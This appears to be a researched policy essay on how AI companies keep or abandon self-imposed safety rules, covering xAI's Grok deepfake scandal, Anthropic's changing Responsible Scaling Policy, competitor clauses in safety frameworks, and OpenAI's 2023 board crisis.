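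Every image in the center's estimate dates from after the day xAI says it learned of the problem. X told the commissioner that by March 6 it had removed 126 abusive posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI could not give a similar figure for its separate app because it had no reliable way to count.

### What staff had said

Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok before the button appeared. A CNN report carried by KEYT cites a source with knowledge of xAI who said Musk had long been "unhappy about over-censoring." The same source said Musk was very unhappy about limits on Grok's image and video generator at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal. Around that time, three members of xAI's small safety team announced that they were leaving, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. The timing alone doesn't show why they left.

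At X, safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. The Decoder's *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Engineer Devin Kim has sued xAI, claiming it fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)).

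Musk had a commercial reason to loosen the limits. Grok lagged well behind ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings, and The Independent reports that he told engineers to emphasize sexual features that would keep users hooked. Grok later rose to sixth among free iPhone apps in the United States. According to a Le Monde report linked in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, but nobody has proved this.

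Most of these accounts come from anonymous or former employees, who may have grievances. The companies' own documents partly support these accounts. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk. X had assessed the image model that Grok used in December 2024, but it didn't update that assessment for the more capable model of July 2025 until March 2026, after the scandal.

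xAI also had a rule against what happened. Its acceptable use policy prohibited sexualizing children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner." The company had adopted a limit but built a product that broke it thousands of times an hour.

### Each restriction and what came before it

X began deleting images and suspending accounts on December 28, before any regulator is known to have contacted it. Restrictions on the feature itself came later.

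| Date | What officials had just done | What xAI and X did |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Ofcom had contacted X on January 5 and demanded an explanation by January 9. The European Commission ordered X that week to preserve documents about Grok. | Only paying subscribers could now get images from the @Grok account. xAI says it also blocked the account from sexualizing identifiable people. |
| January 14 | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok on January 10 and 11. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California then began its own. | X announced that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. xAI extended its block to the other versions of Grok. X also blocked such images in countries where they are illegal. |
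| By June | Canada's commissioner had sent the companies preliminary findings. | xAI stopped free users from making images in the main image tab of its separate app, and improved its detection of requests to remove clothing. |

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives Ofcom's dates, and The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports the Commission's order. *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by OPB, presents the paywall as a response to the Indonesian and Malaysian bans, but according to xAI's dates, the paywall came before the bans.

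The paywall cost X little and may have made money. X lost some activity from free users, which is valuable to advertisers. But the image tool became part of a subscription that cost $8 a month, according to The Nation (2026), so every 10,000 people who subscribed to keep it would have brought in nearly $1 million a year. It is unclear how many did. A British activist called the change "the monetization of abuse." In the paywall's defense, Fortune (2026) notes that it removed most users' access and that X could in theory identify paying customers more easily if they misused the tool. People who didn't pay could still make images in the separate app, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day.

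The January 14 restrictions also removed a feature from paying customers. By then, two governments had cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom had begun an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. X therefore gave up the paid feature only after keeping it had become riskier.

xAI's own chronology complicates this account. If it blocked @Grok from making sexualized deepfakes on January 8, it didn't rely on the paywall alone. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen to nearly 10 percent by January 13 and 14. A paywall reduces the number of images but not necessarily the share that are sexual, so the block or better filters had probably achieved something. The block can't have been complete, or X would have had no reason to announce one for the same account six days later.

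X could have turned image replies off for everyone while it improved its filters, but on January 8 it turned them off only for people who didn't pay. Engineers may also have needed time to write filters that caught every euphemism, which would explain a delay in blocking particular requests. The commissioner considered more than ten days too slow for a company that had known about the problem since December 28.

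Regulators may not deserve all the credit, because bad publicity was growing at the same time, and newspapers covered every investigation.

### Whether the blocks worked

X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It didn't give the original number, so nobody outside the company could tell how many violations remained. The commissioner found that people could still make and share sexualized deepfakes on X.

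Landers, Cuevas and Craig report in *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Grok's separate app also kept producing such images after the January announcement. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok as well and found that it still made sexualized images when told that the people in the photographs had not consented. These tests show that the blocks sometimes failed, but not how often an ordinary user would get past them.

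xAI and X maintain that they took all reasonable steps. They argue that users bear the main responsibility for what they ask Grok to make. xAI has since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, and in a statement quoted by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The commissioner rejected the argument about users because the companies had built, hosted and sold the tool.

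### What regulators have decided

Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken federal privacy law by making sexualized deepfakes without the consent of the people depicted. The commissioner recommended that they suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused to suspend it, the only recommended measure that would have taken the product away from customers, but agreed to the others, which included an annual audit by an outside firm, regular monitoring and a formal process for assessing new products. They could safely refuse because the commissioner has no power to compel compliance, as JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) points out.

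Ofcom can impose fines but had not decided by mid-October whether to do so. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, and that X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. It had determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it does certain things, such as letting users interact with each other or producing pornography (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

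The European Commission opened its investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) notes that X should also have sent the Commission a special assessment before it added any Grok feature that would critically affect those risks. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the act.

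Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although she considers it either part of X's service or a system that X had to include. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." The Commission still hadn't reached a decision in early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve much unless the Commission enforces existing law.

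On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, that X misled the public in January about how well the new blocks worked, and that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable." It seeks $2,500 for each willful violation.

X and xAI adopted their main restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, while Ofcom and the Commission had still not reached final decisions many months later. If the companies were responding to governments at all, they were responding to the two national bans and the prospect of penalties. If these cases end without penalties, the next developer will have less reason to fear them.

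### Self-imposed rules in other industries

xAI's ignored policy is an example of an old problem. Researchers have studied for decades whether companies keep the rules they set themselves, and much of the best evidence comes from pollution, which American factories must report by law.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and operating plants safely. The association didn't publish independent checks on individual members or expel those that didn't comply.

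Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American chemical plants reported from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how harmful each substance was. Because large plants emit more than small ones, they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

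Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. Members improved no faster than non-members and, by some estimates, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a program without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation of membership without the expense of improving.

Members differed from other firms before they joined, so the comparison can't prove that the program slowed them down. The program might also have encouraged non-members to improve, which would hide some of its benefit. But in "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger adjusted for the fact that firms chose whether to join, and estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants.

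A simple calculation shows why a rule without checks is weak. A company that considers only money will keep its rule if

p × F > c

where p is the chance that someone catches it breaking the rule, F is the penalty, and c is what the rule costs to keep. If a rule costs $10 million a year and the penalty is $50 million, the chance has to be above 20 percent. In Responsible Care, both p and F were close to zero.

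Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked what makes firms keep such promises in "Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, a plant that found, reported and corrected its own violations could receive a lower penalty. A plant that used the policy also committed to policing itself. The study examined which of these plants later complied better with the law.

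Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, as the calculation would predict. They were also more likely to keep them if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were much less likely to keep them.

The finding about threats doesn't follow from p × F. Short and Toffel suggest that a threat can weaken a manager's sense of obligation, so that the manager makes promises only to satisfy the regulator. Alternatively, the plants that waited for a threat may have been the most reluctant to begin with, in which case the threat did no harm. Grok is an unpromising case on either explanation, because X restricted it under explicit threat and had recently been fined for breaking European law, and the blocks proved incomplete.

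Both studies apply only partly to AI. Clean Air Act inspectors could enter a plant and measure its emissions against legal standards, but Ofcom couldn't extend its case to xAI. However, AI companies' voluntary commitments might work better than Responsible Care did, because only a few companies make leading chatbots and journalists watch each of them closely. An obscure chemical firm could more easily use its association's good name to avoid scrutiny.

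Outsiders can also see some parts of a single product better than others. The @Grok account posted its images in public, where researchers could count them. xAI restricted that version first and extended the block to the separate app six days later. A company acting in good faith might choose the same order, because public images spread furthest. But images made in the app stay private unless a user shares them, and the annual audits promised to Canada's commissioner depend on xAI's cooperation.

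## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

xAI's policy against sexualized images did not commit the company to doing anything in particular if Grok broke it. Anthropic wrote a more demanding rule in September 2023, when it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the safeguards to be hardest to build.

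### How the pledge was supposed to work

A developer writing a safety framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, lists the safeguards such a model would need, and decides what to do if those safeguards aren't ready. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised in that case to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models."

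The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2, because the model sometimes gave dangerous information but not reliably enough to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own.

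Each level had separate safeguards for training and release. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. It could release the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic without getting seriously useful help from it.

A model can cross a threshold in the middle of training, before anyone tests it. Anthropic therefore planned to test a model each time its effective compute quadrupled. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing used in training and improvements in training methods. The company also wanted its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 60 units of effective compute, the warning would come at 10. A model at 9 units would pass, and Anthropic would test it again by 36 units, well short of 60.

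If a test gave a warning and the safeguards existed, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they didn't exist, it would pause training and investigate. It could resume after building the safeguards, or after showing that the test had been too conservative and writing a better one. If the model was already past the dangerous level, executives would lock down its weights (its numerical parameters) and consider deleting them.

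Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause." During a pause, customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. When Anthropic announced the policy, it argued that the prospect of a temporary pause would give it a reason to solve the safety problems holding up the next model.

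### The first amendments

After a year, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short in four ways. It had finished a round of tests three days late, replaced some tests of autonomy without amending the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to give the promised margin of safety. The company judged that none of this had made its models much riskier.

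Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and stopped requiring a fixed margin. It had a sensible reason for the first change, because it had found that rushing made the tests worse. But it had also missed the deadline, and it could move that deadline without anyone else's permission.

The October 2024 version also softened the response to missing safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would use other measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, found that a new footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

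In 2023 Anthropic had allowed a much narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It wrote then that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom."

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into separate levels. In mid-May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) criticized the company over the missing ASL-4 definition.

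The release of Claude Opus 4 is also the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic couldn't tell from its tests whether the model had reached the biological-weapons threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, including classifiers that blocked dangerous questions and answers. It later said it had done this at reasonable cost, so the company kept to its limit in a case where doing so was affordable.

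### What Anthropic dropped and added in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that commitment when it took effect on February 24, 2026. The company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards but moved stronger ones, such as protecting a model's weights from hostile governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry that it would not promise to follow alone.

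| Version | If the required safeguards are missing | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | It makes an exception only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | It reduces the risk by other means until the safeguards are ready | It may lower its own safeguards and must argue for regulation |
| February 2026 | It publishes its assessment of the risk and its reasons for continuing | It promises no delay |

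Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while its lead lasts. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

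Anthropic also removed a capability threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models hadn't reached it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic had not avoided the analysis, since it did publish a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

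In place of the pledge, Anthropic added three ways for outsiders to judge its conduct:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are "not hard commitments."
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, estimate the total risk from its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. They also cover any unreleased models that pose significant additional risks.
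- Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. They see a nearly complete version and publish their findings.

By April Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals: it had launched ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The first goal was easy to meet because it only required starting projects, and the company has since replaced it with more detailed targets. No model required an outside review when version 3.0 appeared, though Anthropic said it was already running trials.

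Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, largely because of the Risk Reports and the roadmap. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Who can change the policy and who checks it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members. The policy's 2023 version also required board approval and consultation with the Trust. The company must publish an amendment by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give earlier notice.

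The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Employees can report violations anonymously or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and the board gets a summary every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the company's decisions were safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, its fourth revision in less than five months. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April the Trust gained the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, saying some information was too sensitive for a fast-growing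 workforce.

Anthropic also twice rewrote its test for a highly capable model. One way to meet it is now for AI to double the rate of progress. If training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times as effective. But suppose a chip shortage slowed normal progress to threefold a year, and AI systems doing research brought it back up to ninefold. The AI would have doubled the rate, but under the July wording Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic defines the test this way because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The definition is defensible, but the company rewrote it while its own models were approaching the threshold, and crossing the threshold can oblige it to wait.

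Anthropic can still choose to stop, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026. Anthropic's policy has made this explicit since April, and the company now says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for the change has four steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers together.
2. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.
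3. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence what others do.
4. A pause by Anthropic alone could therefore leave the world less safe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone." According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

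The argument's second and third steps depend on how long the pause would last. A developer that paused for two months to finish classifiers would probably still be near the front afterward, but one that waited for security that even governments find difficult to achieve might never catch up. The original pledge covered both kinds of pause, and Anthropic could have kept it for short ones.

The argument also leaves out the effect of Anthropic's releases on its competitors, who may hurry to match them. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A company that continues gives up that chance, though nobody knows how governments would have responded.

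In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies of the danger, but its test results were rarely clear. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

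Governments had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety. The safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible." The company could have kept the pledge by defining those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

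Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good reason to give the decision to somebody else, but Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold.

### Whether the pledge ever bound Anthropic

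Critics replied that Anthropic had never really committed itself, because it had promised to pause under certain conditions but could change those conditions whenever it liked. It would therefore pause only if its leaders wanted to when the time came, and they could have done that without a promise. Some critics were angrier about the impression Anthropic had given. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, many people believed the pledge was binding, and the company did not correct them.

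No one could have forced Anthropic to pause, as critics say, but the pledge still had some effect. It gave employees a deadline for building the ASL-3 safeguards, and the company could abandon it only in public and with some damage to its reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has now given up on hard commitments, but he considers it more honest to break them openly than to break them silently later.

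Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge and explain why. But Anthropic could have made the pledge harder to change, for example by requiring the Trust's consent or six months' notice. Williams and Freund themselves suggest less burdensome commitments it could have added, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

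### A promise worth making and not worth keeping

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but is no longer the best one when it is time to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defenses there. If people build anyway, the government will find it better to protect the houses than to let them flood. People foresee this, so they build.

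An AI developer can face the same problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance it will one day have a dangerous model ready before the safeguards. Pausing would then cost it $1 billion, while releasing the model would cost an expected $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If people believe today that it would pause, it gains $300 million because good researchers join and cautious customers buy.

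| | Gain today | Expected cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, and it would release | $0 | 20% of $200 million = $40 million | −$40 million |
| A promise that people believe and it would keep | $300 million | 20% of $1 billion = $200 million | +$100 million |

The company does better by promising to pause and meaning it. But once the dangerous model exists, the company already has the $300 million that the promise brought in, and releasing costs $800 million less than pausing. Managers who care only about money will release, even if they were sincere when they made the promise. Researchers and customers who can foresee this won't believe the promise, so the company won't get the $300 million.

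The company could make its promise to pause believable by agreeing in advance to pay a penalty of more than $800 million for breaking it. Pausing would then cost less than releasing, so the company would pause and never have to pay the penalty. On average, it would be $140 million better off than if it had promised nothing. A company that wants the benefits of a safety pledge therefore has a selfish reason to accept a punishment for breaking it.

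Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new economic rules take effect only after two years. Two years is a long time in AI, but a shorter delay would still have stopped Anthropic from changing a threshold just before its models reached it.

It is less clear that Anthropic's decision was a case of time inconsistency. A company that changes its mind after learning something important is revising its plan. Anthropic says it learned that tests are ambiguous and governments are slow, and it could not have been sure of either in 2023. But the main part of its explanation is competition, which was foreseeable. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not pause, and it had already considered and rejected using their models as an excuse.

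### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic is not the only developer whose safeguards depend on what other companies do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with high-risk capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

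The reasoning behind such clauses is that a terrorist who can get help from an unguarded model has little need to get past OpenAI's filters. The filters therefore prevent less harm than before, but they still cost money and annoy legitimate customers.

Williams and colleagues object that a company would have to know three things to use the clause properly. The first is how capable the other model is, but developers struggle to measure even their own models. The second is how good the other company's safeguards are, but some are secret and others can't be seen from a model's answers. The third is how much the total risk would rise, but the frameworks the researchers examined don't explain how to work this out. A company under pressure to release will be tempted to resolve each doubt in its own favor.

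They also argue that total risk can rise even if a similar model is already available. Some harms grow with the number of users. If weak safeguards seriously harm one user in 100,000, a company with 10 million users harms 100 people, and a company with 500 million users that copies those safeguards harms another 5,000. This objection is strongest for harms such as encouraging delusions, which OpenAI's framework doesn't cover. For weapons, their more important point is that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. A second unguarded model can therefore help an attacker who already has the first.

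Small increases can also add up. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 10 percent, judging that too little to matter, the total rises by 61 percent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor slows this process, but the competitor may have a similar clause and be comparing itself with an even less protective company. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone, which is what Anthropic said it feared would happen if it paused.

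Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor's crashes had killed more people. An aviation regulator can refuse such a request, but an AI company that wants to use the clause usually decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the rest of OpenAI's framework. It classifies the provisions by how strongly each pushes someone to act, from allowing an action to encouraging, requesting and finally demanding it. It also compares the framework's contents with 24 categories of AI risk from the academic literature.

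OpenAI prioritizes testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. By the researchers' count, it does not prioritize 21 of the 24 categories. The gap is less serious than the count suggests, because the list includes problems such as unfair discrimination and environmental damage, which a framework for sudden mass harm was never meant to address.

The researchers also found that the framework, which they note is only a PDF, demands nothing. This is partly because they reserve the word "demand" for requirements that no one can work around. By that definition, no voluntary policy could demand anything.

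Coggins and colleagues' findings about OpenAI's chief executive are more informative because they are based on the company's own wording. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, decides how much money the work gets, and may accept or reject its recommendations. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says must not be able to "filibuster." A board committee oversees his decisions. Coggins and colleagues say that Sam Altman co-leads this committee, but he left it in September 2024.

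Anthropic's arrangement is fairly similar, in that two executives make the final decision on most releases. Both companies have given their safety staff informal authority at most.

### Scores for voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft and helping people recognize AI-generated content.

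In "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into specific criteria and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reason to keep their security measures secret, so a zero shows that outsiders can't verify the promise but doesn't prove that the company broke it.

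At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Williams and colleagues list 13 organizations that had published a framework by October 2025. Twelve of them were signatories, so eight of the 20 signatories had not published one eight months after the deadline. In March 2026, Williams and Freund still counted 12 companies with such frameworks.

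Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks in "Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks" (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies specified the capability level at which they would pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully.

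The Seoul signatories had also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because it now lets the company continue after concluding that the risk is high. Anthropic could perhaps argue that each company chooses its own thresholds and may set them very high. The Seoul agreement has no court or inspector to settle this.

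Some of these promises are becoming law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what the developer in the example above would save by releasing its model. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

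## OpenAI's board and other bodies with the power to say no

Anthropic could rewrite its pledge to pause because the people who made it could also amend it. OpenAI's directors had firmer power in 2023. Their nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and they could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. They dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, but five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

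### The board's legal position

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in charge. Microsoft invested billions of dollars but had no vote on who sat on that board. The independent directors held no shares, so a profitable release could not make them richer.

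OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Removing Altman took four votes, so everyone except him and Brockman had to agree. If the three directors who resigned earlier that year had stayed, those four would have been one vote short.

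### November 17 to 22, 2023

Around noon on Friday, November 17, the directors fired Altman on a video call. OpenAI's statement (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures the same day.

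On Saturday, investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the purchase in doubt. The directors agreed in principle to reinstate Altman and resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, wanted to rehire them both. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. They had also asked Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, but he declined to negotiate.

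By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join that group unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. The old board got Altman to accept an investigation into his conduct, and it initially kept him and Brockman off the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

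### What the directors did not control

The directors had the right to decide who ran OpenAI, and nobody else involved could legally overrule them. But Microsoft supplied the computers and had a license to OpenAI's technology, the staff knew how to build the models, and Thrive had the money to buy employees' shares. Without them, the board would have governed an organization with little besides its mission.

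The share sale gave employees a direct reason to want Altman back. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the price Thrive had agreed to pay could see them become almost worthless if her colleagues left, so every signature on the letter gave her another reason to sign. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, because its chief technology officer publicly promised to match people's pay. Signing also required little of employees, since nobody had to resign unless the board refused their demands.

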